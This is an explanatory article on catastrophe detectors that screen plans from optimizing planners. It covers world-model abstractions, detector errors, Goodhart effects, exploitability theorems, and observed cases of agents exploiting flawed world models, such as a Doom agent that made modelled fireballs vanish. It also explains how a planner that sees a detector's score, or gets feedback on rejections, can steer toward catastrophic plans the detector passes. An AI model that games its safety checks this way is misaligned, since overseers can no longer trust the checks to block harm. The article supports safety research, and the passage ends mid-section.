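# Catastrophe detectors under optimization pressure: why planners find what the detector misses

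## What is a catastrophe detector, and why make a planner pass one?

A catastrophe detector is a test that classifies the predicted outcome of a plan as catastrophic or safe. It works alongside a planner, a system that compares many possible plans by their predicted outcomes and picks one. Planners control robots, self-driving cars and, more recently, software agents that operate a computer for someone. A catastrophe here is an outcome so bad that the people responsible would not accept it even once, such as a car hitting a pedestrian at speed, as opposed to taking a slow route.

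Designers hope to let the planner search freely for the best plan and forbid only the plans the detector flags. How well this works depends on the information the detector uses, which is always a simplified description of the world.

### How the arrangement works

1. The planner proposes a set of candidate plans.
2. A world model predicts what each plan would do. The world model is the description, learned or written by hand, that the planner uses for its predictions.
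3. The detector reads each prediction and rejects the plans that it rates catastrophic.
4. The planner scores the survivors by how well they serve its goal, and carries out the best one.

In symbols, let $M(p)$ be the predicted outcome of plan $p$, $U$ the planner's score, and $D$ the detector, with $D = 1$ for "catastrophic". From the set $P$ of candidates the planner then picks

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P,\; D(M(p)) = 0} U(M(p)).$$

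Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built a version of this for agents that use a computer by clicking and typing. A large language model, acting as the world model, predicts each candidate action's immediate effect on the screen and likely longer-term effect on the task, then lists the written safety policies those effects would violate. A fixed rule converts the list into a risk score, and the agent chooses among the actions whose scores are within a threshold. If no action meets the threshold, the agent receives the predicted risks as feedback, revises its plan and proposes new actions, up to a set number of attempts.

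The motivating case is an agent that sets up a Python project and changes the version of Python that the operating system relies on to get the code running. This works, but it also breaks package managers and critical services, and recovery can mean reinstalling the system. A check on the action alone would probably allow the change, whereas a check on its predicted consequences might stop it.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish predicting the state that follows an action from judging whether that state is safe. A model can predict states well but be useless at judging their safety until someone supplies the safety policies.

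In robotics, the detector is usually a safety filter, which checks one proposed action at a time and replaces any it rejects with a backup action, such as braking.

### One summary, one verdict

No model holds all the detail of the world. A world model works with an abstraction, a coarse description that maps many different detailed states of the world to the same summary. Write $x$ for a detailed state and $\varphi(x)$ for its summary. The detector is a function of the summary alone, so

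$$\varphi(x) = \varphi(x') \;\Rightarrow\; D(\varphi(x)) = D(\varphi(x')).$$

If $x$ is catastrophic and $x'$ is harmless, the detector is wrong about one of them. Enlarging the classifier or training it on more data doesn't help, because the abstraction has already removed the difference between $x$ and $x'$.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove this as a proposition and demonstrate it in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball towards a goal in a maze with a single block, which is visible to the camera. The world model compresses the camera images and the ball's motion into 192 numbers. The researchers prepared 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball position, velocity and proposed action. Only the block's position differed within each pair, making the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

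A filter that used the planner's own summary could not tell the two scenes apart in any of the 600 pairs. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The images showed the block, but the summary did not preserve its position. The researchers then trained a separate encoder on safety labels alone, with a summary of only 20 numbers. A filter that used this summary judged both scenes correctly in 86% of the pairs, so the size of the summary mattered much less than which distinctions it kept.

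Everyday language also compresses the world. "Poisonous" feels like one property, with a single scale from harmless to deadly. But poisonous molecules form a very complicated region of the space of possible molecules, and very similar molecules can fall on opposite sides of its boundary. Methanol differs from ethanol by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, and people who drink it instead of ethanol can go blind or die.

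"Nothing poisonous" is a good enough instruction for a cook, who works with a few dozen familiar ingredients. But a planner that searches over every molecule it can describe needs the exact boundary between what is poisonous and what isn't. And if its world model records a drink only as "clear, forty per cent alcohol", the detector will classify methanol and ethanol the same way.

### Written tests and learned tests

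Some detectors are formal predicates, mathematical conditions that specify exactly which states of a world model count as failures. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses one for a simulated car that must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. With the obstacle at the origin and the car at position $(p_x, p_y)$, the car has failed exactly when $p_x^2 + p_y^2 < 0.5^2$.

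The same researchers also wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. No one has a formula for that, so they labelled observations as safe or unsafe and fitted a classifier that gives safe states positive values and unsafe states negative ones. Both tests apply to states of a model. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfect solution on the learned model could only assure that the robot will try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

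The two kinds of detector fail in different ways. A predicate applies exactly as written, so it fails when it is written badly. For example, a condition on distance to an obstacle rules out collisions but permits every spill. Predicates for broader aims are harder to write. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that a formal ban on harming people needs formal definitions of harm and causation. They note that theoretical proposals exist for both, but that neither term is easy to formalise in general.

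Designers who use a learned classifier don't have to define a catastrophe themselves, but they don't choose the classifier's boundary either. Near the labelled examples, the boundary tends to follow the labels, including any that are wrong. Far from them, it lies wherever the fitting procedure happened to put it.

### Three places for an error

When a plan passes the detector and ends badly, the fault can lie in the world model's prediction, in what the abstraction omits, or in the definition of catastrophe. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the first two faults fairly clearly in two kitchen experiments with a robot arm.

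In one experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The world model could recognise a spill in colour images once the rice was out, so its summary could represent the catastrophe, but it often failed to predict one. In 50 trials with a full bottle, it gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A second model, which also received readings from a touch sensor on the robot's finger, made that mistake on only one sequence.

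In the other experiment, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. Colour images reveal temperature poorly, so a summary built from them can leave it out. A filter that learned from colour images alone failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera added, the filter lifted it in all 20.

The two faults overlap somewhat. The rice forecast went wrong because the model had no information about whether the bottle was full, which is also an omission. A workable test is whether the catastrophe would show up in the summary after it had happened. A spill would show up, but overheated wax often would not, at least in colour images.

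The definition can be wrong even when the prediction is right and the summary complete. Kim and colleagues counted a spill as more than five visible grains of rice, so an action that drops four grains is safe by definition. They counted the wax as overheated when the average brightness of its region in the thermal image exceeded a set level, so a small hot spot in a cool pan would not count. Both definitions are sensible for an experiment, but like any detector's definition, they are stand-ins for what people care about. With a learned classifier, the stand-in is a fitted boundary that no one can read directly.

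Distinguishing the three matters because they need different repairs. A better forecast won't fix a bad definition, and if the model lacks a variable, rewording the definition won't add it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish errors of state, dynamics and specification in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works. They warn that a planner can report no violations in its model and still be unsafe if the model leaves out the relevant event.

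### False alarms and missed catastrophes

A detector can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm by rejecting a harmless plan, or it can miss a catastrophe by rating a plan safe that would be catastrophic if carried out. Most detectors produce a score and compare it with a threshold, so designers can reduce misses by moving the threshold and accepting more false alarms. How many more they have to accept depends on the abstraction.

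The rice experiment shows that a filter can also block harmless pours. Kim and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that it should let through about 12% of the spills. Both filters then allowed the pour in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% of the pours and the filter with colour images alone allowed 18%. The colour-only filter was therefore about as safe as the other but much less useful.

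People usually grade a detector by its accuracy on typical plans. They collect ordinary cases, label them, and count how often the detector's verdict matches the label. Such cases are easy to gather, and the measure is fair as long as future cases resemble the tested ones. Dalrymple and colleagues stress the importance of that condition. A million miles without intervention justifies some confidence in a self-driving car, but that record may stop applying if human drivers start to drive more aggressively around such cars.

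Accuracy has a second weakness, which appears even when the cases stay the same. Catastrophes are rare. If 10 plans in 10,000 are catastrophic, a detector that passes everything is 99.9% accurate and misses all ten. Real detectors show milder versions of this:

- In the wax experiment, the figures that Kim and colleagues report for predictions 16 steps ahead work out at 97.6% accuracy for the model with the thermal camera. Only a tenth of the samples were unsafe, and the model missed a fifth of those.
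- Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven language models as predictors of risk on recorded runs of software and household agents. Fairly strong accuracy coexisted with weak detection of the risky cases, and several models caught far fewer risks when they had to predict beyond the next action. Some of the more accurate models missed more risks than less accurate ones.

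The share of catastrophes caught, or recall, is therefore the more informative number. It can also mislead, because it averages over all kinds of hazard. In the maze of Mootz and colleagues, the filter on the planner's own summary accepted only 1.8% of hazardous actions overall, in line with its 2% target, but it accepted 15.3% of those where the block caused the hazard. The overall rate was low because the filter handled other hazards well, such as the maze's own walls.

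### Why ask only for this much

Defining a catastrophe looks like a smaller task, perhaps a much smaller one, than specifying good outcomes in full. A full specification has to compare every possible outcome with every other, across everything people value. A detector only has to separate the intolerable outcomes from the rest. For example, a detector meant to rule out wars and pandemics doesn't need to flag a world in which people still die of cancer.

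Mistakes about catastrophes also matter more than mistakes about ordinary outcomes. If the planner's score is slightly off, the plan is usually only slightly worse, and people can notice and adjust. They can't rely on adjusting afterward when an outcome is unacceptable even once, so it makes sense to work most carefully on detecting those outcomes. And because the detector sits outside the planner, engineers can add one to an existing planner.

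The scheme assumes that acceptable plans exist. If every course of action, including doing nothing, might end in catastrophe, even a perfect detector will reject them all. A more serious problem is that the boundary between catastrophic and acceptable plans can be enormously complex, even though the detector outputs only one bit. The label "poisonous" is similar, since it is a yes-or-no judgment with a complex boundary. Someone still has to write the boundary down, or a model has to learn it. Learning it is more promising if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. This is the conjecture that very different learners settle on the same high-level concepts.

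Making a planner pass a detector can clearly help on a small scale. Without a filter, the maze planner of Mootz and colleagues reached 72% of the goals it could reach, and 48% of all its runs ended with the ball touching a wall or the block. With the filter that used the separate safety encoder, it still reached 72% of the goals, and contacts fell to 7%. The filter on the planner's own summary cut contacts further, to 4%, but rejected so many safe actions that the planner reached only 39% of the goals.

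These results come from one simulated maze and 150 runs per filter. The researchers set each filter's threshold using random actions, and the 2% bound on accepted hazards holds for new actions drawn the same way. They write that extending the bound to actions a planner proposes is future work.

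## Why does a search for plans that pass return the detector's mistakes?

A planner can choose a catastrophic plan most of the time even if the detector misses very few catastrophes, because the planner picks the highest-scoring plan that passes rather than a random one. If missed catastrophes tend to score well, the planner will pick them more often than their small number suggests.

### A million plans

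Suppose a planner compares 1,000,000 candidate plans:

- 900,000 are safe, and the detector passes all of them.
- 100,000 are catastrophic. The detector catches 99.9% of these, so 100 slip through.

On paper this is an excellent detector. It raises no false alarms and gives the right verdict on 99.99% of the plans.

Each plan also has a task score. The safe plans' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The catastrophic plans' scores have the same spread but a mean of 3, because these plans take shortcuts.

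A randomly chosen passing plan has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being a missed catastrophe (100 out of 900,100), but the highest-scoring passing plan has about a 92% chance.

The gap between those figures comes from how quickly the odds change with the score. Among passing plans with score $s$, the odds of a missed catastrophe against a safe plan are

$$\frac{100}{900{,}000}\cdot\frac{\phi(s-3)}{\phi(s)} = \frac{e^{\,3s-4.5}}{9{,}000},$$

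where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. At a score of 0, the odds are about 1 to 810,000. At 3 they are 1 to 100, at about 4.5 they are even, and at 5.5 they are 18 to 1. The best of the 900,000 safe plans typically scores about 4.8, and the best of the 100 missed catastrophes about 5.5. Averaging over every score the best safe plan might have gives

$$P = 1 - \int \Phi(s-3)^{100}\, dF(s) \approx 0.92, \qquad F(s) = \Phi(s)^{900{,}000},$$

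where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $F$ is the distribution of the best safe score.

Someone who checked 5,000 passing plans at random would more likely than not find no missed catastrophes. Yet about 22 of the 100 highest-scoring passing plans are missed catastrophes, as are about 7 of the top 10.

With fewer candidates in the same proportions, the risk is much lower:

| Candidate plans | Missed catastrophes expected | Chance that the best passing plan is one |
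|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 92% |

Only the amount of search differs between rows, while the detector and the 1-in-9,000 chance for a random passing plan stay the same.

A better detector helps, but searching more candidates can erase the gain. If the detector misses one catastrophe in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the figure for a million candidates falls from 92% to about 30%. With ten million candidates, it rises to about two thirds.

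### The assumption that does the work

This effect comes almost entirely from the assumption that catastrophic shortcuts score better. With a million candidates and the original detector, lowering the catastrophic plans' mean score from 3 to 2 cuts the chance that the best plan is a missed catastrophe from 92% to just under 25%. A mean of 1 cuts it to about 0.9%. If catastrophic plans have no scoring advantage, the chance is 1 in 9,000, however long the planner searches. If they score worse than safe plans, more search makes the chosen plan safer.

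Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the task. A plan that ignores a limit has options that plans that respect it lack, and some of those options are quicker or use fewer resources, as when the agent changes the operating system's version of Python to get a project running. But many catastrophes also ruin the task. A car that crashes doesn't arrive, so scoring a planner on arrival already favors plans that avoid most crashes.

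But the advantage doesn't have to hold for catastrophic plans in general. If only 10 of the 100 missed catastrophes are good shortcuts and the other 90 score like safe plans, the chance is still about 30%.

The result also depends on the shape of the distributions. Normal distributions have thin tails, so very high scores are extremely rare, and a head start of 3 raises the odds more and more as the score increases. With double-exponential distributions that have the same means and standard deviations but thicker tails, the odds stop rising once the score passes 3, and the chance levels off just under 0.8%. The example therefore shows that a tiny miss rate can produce a large failure rate, but not that it usually will.

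### Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here the measure, or proxy, is a high score and a pass from the detector, and the goal is a plan that is actually good.

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. The regressional, extremal and adversarial mechanisms matter most for a planner with a detector.

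**Regressional Goodhart** happens whenever a proxy equals the goal plus some error. Choosing the option with the highest proxy value favours good options, but also options with large positive errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this makes decision-makers expect too much even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are each truly worth 0, and each is estimated with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. With a million such options, the average overestimate is about 4.9.

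This is usually the mildest form, because the top-scoring option may still be the best choice, just less good than it looked. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form to beat, since a planner can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to mark down a high estimate. But marking down every plan by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged. To choose differently in the million-plan example, a planner would need to know that scores above 4.5 are more likely to belong to catastrophes than to safe plans. A designer who can't identify the missed catastrophes is unlikely to know how they score.

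**Extremal Goodhart** happens when search leaves the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Suppose we plot every possible plan's proxy value against its goal value, and the plans all lie inside a circle. Among ordinary plans the two values rise together, so a longer search improves both at first. Eventually the planner reaches the point on the circle's edge where the proxy is largest, and the goal is only average there. *Embedded Agency* notes that such failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they involve a sharp change as the system scales up.

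*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a useful proxy gives its highest score to the worst output. Three possible outputs have true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the first two correctly, and the third is rare, so the reward looks informative on ordinary outputs. But strong optimization favours the third because it has the highest reward.

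In the million-plan example, the detector catches 99.9% of catastrophes at every score, so there is no extremal effect. A detector trained on ordinary plans may well miss a larger share of the catastrophes among extreme plans, which would make the result worse.

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim treats the regressional and extremal forms as mistakes of over-optimization that people should be able to avoid. That is fair if designers know roughly how much search is too much. In the example, that limit depends on the miss rate and on the score advantage of the missed catastrophes. The score advantage is especially hard to measure because the detector has failed to flag the relevant plans.

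**Adversarial Goodhart** happens when an agent deliberately makes the proxy come apart from the goal. It needs a planner that knows something about the detector, and the arithmetic above doesn't cover it. (The fourth mechanism, causal Goodhart, comes from acting on something that merely accompanies the goal. Muting a smoke alarm doesn't put out the fire.)

### How the tail of the errors decides whether search helps

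*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a mathematical essay, examines how hard one should optimize a flawed measurement, or proxy. In its model, the proxy is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an independent error, and optimizing means selecting options with $U$ above a rising threshold $t$. The planner faces no restraint, such as a penalty for leaving a base distribution.

The answer depends on the cheapest way to reach a high total, where "cheap" means not too improbable. For a standard normal variable, the improbability of a value $x$ grows roughly as $x^2/2$ on a logarithmic scale. To reach a total of 8:

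- Getting all 8 from one component costs 32.
- Getting 4 from each costs $8 + 8 = 16$.

The most likely way to get a high total is therefore a mixture of real value and error. If the two have equal variance, half of every extra unit of proxy is real value.

Now suppose the probability densities fall off only as $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$, which is a heavy tail. The joint density is proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{8}} \approx e^{-2.8}$ when one component supplies all 8, and to $e^{-(2+2)} = e^{-4}$ when each supplies 4. The first case is more likely, so one component supplies almost all of the total, and if the error has the heavier tail, that component is the error.

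The essay states two results of this kind:

- If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, then $E[V \mid U > t]$ falls back to $E[V]$ as $t$ rises. A little selection helps, but extreme selection does no better than a random pick.
- If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, as with a normal or bounded error, the expected value keeps growing as selection gets harder, provided the value itself has no upper limit.

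The essay calls the first case "catastrophic Goodhart". Here "catastrophic" means that the search is wasted, not that it leads to a crash or a poisoning. When value and error are independent, selecting for a high proxy never gives a lower average value than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that heavy-tailed errors remain a problem even with a penalty for leaving a base distribution.

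Search does actual harm only if large errors go together with low value. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* raises roughly this objection to its model, arguing that error and value are unlikely to be independent because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more imitation faces than people.

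Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. Let the goal $G$ and the error $\xi$ be jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and let the proxy be $M = G + \xi$. Then for large $m$

$$E[G \mid M > m] \sim \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m.$$

They assume that the goal varies more than the error ($a > b$), which makes the fraction positive, so the goal keeps rising with the proxy. They call this result benign, although the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero among the selected options.

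The assumption $a > b$ matters for detectors because the fraction can be negative when the error varies more than the goal and tends to be large where the goal is low. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the fraction is $-0.25$, so each extra unit of proxy lowers the goal by a quarter of a unit, even if the tails are thin.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors accompany small values of the goal. The goal can't go below 0 and averages 1 before any selection. Selecting for higher values of the proxy pushes the goal's average toward 0. For one setting of their parameters, the average is about 0.01 when the proxy is above 10 and about 0.0001 when it is above 100. In this family, the average falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest.

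A missed catastrophe also combines a terrible true value with a good score, so its error is about as large as the harm it would do. That is why the million-plan example ends badly even though all its scores have thin tails.

The relation between proxy score and true reward can also be different at the very top of the ranking than it is overall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes this effect exactly for best-of-n selection, in which a system draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The average true reward starts at 0.31. With one proxy, it rises to about 0.68 as $n$ grows, then falls towards 0.10 as the system comes to select the same bad output nearly every time. With a second proxy, whose largest error is on an already common output, selection lowers the average true reward from the start.

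*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes measuring this directly, by checking how true quality varies with score rank near the top of a fixed pool. This suits planners because they use only the ranks to pick the best plan. But the method needs labelled outcomes, so someone has to recognise which of the top-scoring plans are catastrophes that the detector missed.

### Blind selection and deliberate aim

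So far we have assumed a blind search, in which the planner draws candidates without regard to the detector and selects missed catastrophes because they score well. Lowering the miss rate still helps a lot in this case. If the detector misses a tenth as many catastrophes, the planner needs about ten times as many candidates to come across the same number of misses.

A planner that can use information about the detector can quickly find a blind spot that random search would rarely hit. Suppose a catastrophic plan passes only if 20 independent yes-or-no features all have particular values. A random catastrophic plan has all 20 about once in a million draws. But if the detector's underlying score improves a little with each correct feature, a planner that can see the score can flip each feature in turn, keep the changes that help, and get all 20 right in about 20 trials.

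This can happen even if the planner has no intent to deceive. An ordinary search that aims partly for a low risk score will move towards plans with lower scores, whether those plans are safer or the detector misjudges them. Explanations of why a plan was rejected can also guide the search. Chen and colleagues' agent receives predicted risks after a rejection, which help it find a safe route, but the same feedback could lead a search to dangerous plans that the detector passes.

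A planner with a good model of its detector could also work out in advance which plans would pass. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) measured how true quality changes as optimization against a learned reward increases. They did not expect their measurements to capture this kind of deliberate manipulation, because they judged their models too weak for it, and they warned that their fitted curves might break down for models capable of it.

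So whether a blind search finds the detector's errors depends mainly on how common they are. A planner that directs its search needs errors to exist and a way to find them. Mathematicians have results on whether such errors exist.

### Every imperfect world model misranks something

In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University study planners that use a wrong description of how the world responds to actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value $J(\pi)$ is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Let $T$ be the true dynamics and $T'$ the planner's model of them. The pair is exploitable if two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exist with

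$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

When a planner switches from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the result improves in its model but gets worse in the world.

The definition adapts one from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which keeps the dynamics fixed and compares a true reward with a proxy reward. The paper calls the pair hackable if the two rewards rank some two policies in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the other rooms together. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order, even though it ignores the kitchen.

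That second proxy is safe only if the robot can't randomise its choices. If it can, it could clean the attic half the time, which is truly worth 0.5, or always clean the kitchen, which is worth 1. The proxy scores these policies 0.5 and 0, so it prefers the worse one. Allowing randomised policies adds intermediate options to compare, and the proxy ranks some of them in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy reward is hackable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant and so values every policy equally.

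The Edinburgh and Stanford researchers prove the corresponding theorem for world models. If a policy set contains an open set, every pair of dynamics that rank the policies differently is exploitable, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem still applies to sets of only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets also contain open sets.

The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof works with slopes instead:

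1. At any policy, look at the direction of small changes that raises its value fastest under $T$, and the corresponding direction under $T'$.
2. If these directions differ, some small change raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. The policies just before and just after the change form an exploiting pair.
3. If the directions agree throughout an open set, they agree everywhere. This follows because the value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions are rigid enough that their behaviour on a small region fixes their behaviour elsewhere. The two dynamics then rank all policies identically.

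The same argument yields Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case.

This theorem doesn't cover a planner that compares a fixed list of candidates, even a million of them, because a finite list contains no open set. For finite lists, Skalse and colleagues prove that some informative but imperfect proxy reward is always unhackable, as long as the list isn't degenerate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a counterexample with three policies to show that there is no equivalent general guarantee of an imperfect but safe model for dynamics. All possible dynamics rank those three policies identically, so no pair of them is exploitable, and the counterexample doesn't show that exploitation is inevitable on finite lists. The paper leaves open what conditions would ensure safety there.

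### The safe horizon

Because exact agreement is too much to ask, the same researchers also consider approximate agreement. Dynamics are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if the two values disagree about some pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction. Let $\delta$ be the worst error in the model's one-step predictions, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that $T$ and $T'$ give to any event after any state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, define

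$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

No $\varepsilon$-exploitation is possible on any policy set, finite or infinite, if the planner's effective horizon is at most $H$. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. It is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter much to the planner, so $\gamma = 0.9$ gives a horizon of 10 steps.

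For $\varepsilon = 1$, which tolerates a reversal worth one step's maximum reward, the formula simplifies to $H = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$:

- With $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps.
- With $\delta = 0.0001$, it is 101 steps.

A model that is a hundred times as accurate therefore buys about ten times as much foresight.

This result is encouraging because it means that any amount of search over a short horizon is safe if the model is good enough. But $\delta$ is the worst error over all states and actions, including ones that never appear in testing. If one action always leads to one state and the model predicts another, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ is 2 steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

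Catastrophes also widen the range of rewards. Suppose ordinary steps earn between 0 and 1 and a catastrophic step earns −999, so the range is 1,000. Tolerating a reversal worth one ordinary unit then means setting $\varepsilon = 0.001$ in the formula. The safe horizon drops from 101 steps to about 3.7 for $\delta = 0.0001$, and from 11 to about 1.1 for $\delta = 0.01$.

The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't imply that trouble begins at step 102. The researchers prove that any longer horizon is unsafe for at least one pair of dynamics. Their proof uses a world with one rewarding state and one dead end, where the model is wrong about which action risks the dead end. Other pairs do better than the worst case. In two exploitable examples with three states and an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with the theorem's upper bounds of about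 8.8 and 8.5. The models in both examples were very inaccurate, with $\delta$ of 0.81 and 0.64.

### What the theorem leaves open

The exploitability theorem proves that a reversal exists somewhere, but not that any reversal is large. Two policies that differ by only a millionth of a unit of reward, in opposite directions, satisfy the definition. The researchers consider small, rare reversals unlikely to matter for safety.

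It also doesn't prove that a search will reach one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They point out that their definition is symmetric, so it also counts a policy with a low proxy value and a high true value, which a planner would pass over. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

The theorem also does not prove that the misranked policies are catastrophes. It deals only with values and does not include a detector. A designer could add one by giving flagged outcomes a very low reward, and the theorem would then apply to the combined score. But the reversal it guarantees might be between two safe policies, one slightly slower than the other.

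A stricter definition excludes some harmless cases. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, count a policy as reward hacking only if optimizing the proxy gives it less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. Under that definition, a planner that improves on the base policy, but by less than it could have, isn't hacking.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that, within its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. The paper also proves a more hopeful result: however little information the designers can supply, there is some proxy that a sufficiently weak agent can pursue and still improve on present performance.

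## Has this been observed in systems that plan?

Researchers have observed this in some of the planners they have tested, but not all. The exploitability theorem guarantees only that an imperfect world model misranks some pair of policies, so experiments are needed to find out whether an ordinary search selects the worse one. Published cases go back to at least 2018. In 2026, one group measured how often planners find a plan that works and then drop it for an adversarial plan, which the model rates as good but which fails in reality.

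### Fireballs and a reactor

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to play a scenario from the video game *Doom* in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to fit a world model that predicted the next frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained the agent entirely inside the model, where the death prediction functioned much like a catastrophe detector.

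In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from shooting at all in some runs, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent had an unusual advantage because it received the world model's internal state as input and could learn to manipulate it directly.

Ha and Schmidhuber also varied how random the model's predictions were. With almost no randomness, the agent survived 2,086 steps on average in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than random play (210). The search explains at most part of that gap, because the model's monsters never fired at this setting, whatever the agent did, so the agent could not learn to dodge. With noisier predictions, the agent averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game, where 750 counts as solving the task. The noise made the model's errors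 harder to exploit, but adding even more lowered the real score to 753.

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) describes a case closer to a safety failure. The task was to raise the output of a simulated chemical reactor from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour by adjusting three valves. The researchers trained a neural network on records of conventional controllers running the process, then searched for the valve settings with the best predicted result. The resulting plan changed the valves abruptly. When they applied it to the simulated reactor, the process differed widely from the forecast and the pressure exceeded its limit of 300 kilopascals.

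The same researchers found that in Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the learned model was very accurate after a few episodes and the search did not exploit it. In Half-cheetah, where a simulated two-legged animal has to run, the planner controls more joints, and the search exploited the model easily. Gradient-based search, which calculates the direction in which to change each action, was the stronger of two search methods but did worse in Half-cheetah. It drove the simulator into unstable states, while a cruder method based on random sampling still produced a running animal. Boney and colleagues suggest that this may be why planners had rarely used gradient-based search with learned models.

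### Executing the plan after every round

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) counted how often a search ends in an adversarial plan, which neither of the papers above did. It tested three published world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. Each model encodes camera images as lists of numbers and predicts how actions will change those numbers. The planner gets a picture of the goal and looks for the actions whose predicted result is closest to it. The remaining distance is the plan's predicted cost.

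Their main planner uses the cross-entropy method, the random sampling method that Boney and colleagues had also tried:

1. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a probability distribution.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence leads, and calculate its cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost, and refit the distribution to them.
4. Repeat for 30 rounds, then return the average of the final distribution as the plan.

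The search therefore compares 9,000 candidates, and each round concentrates on the region that looked best in the previous round. This is more directed than the blind search in the million-plan example, but it doesn't use the world model's internals.

Researchers usually execute only the search's final plan. Tian and colleagues also executed the plan the planner would have returned after each earlier round of search, starting from the same position every time. This shows whether more search improves the plan in the simulator or only in the model.

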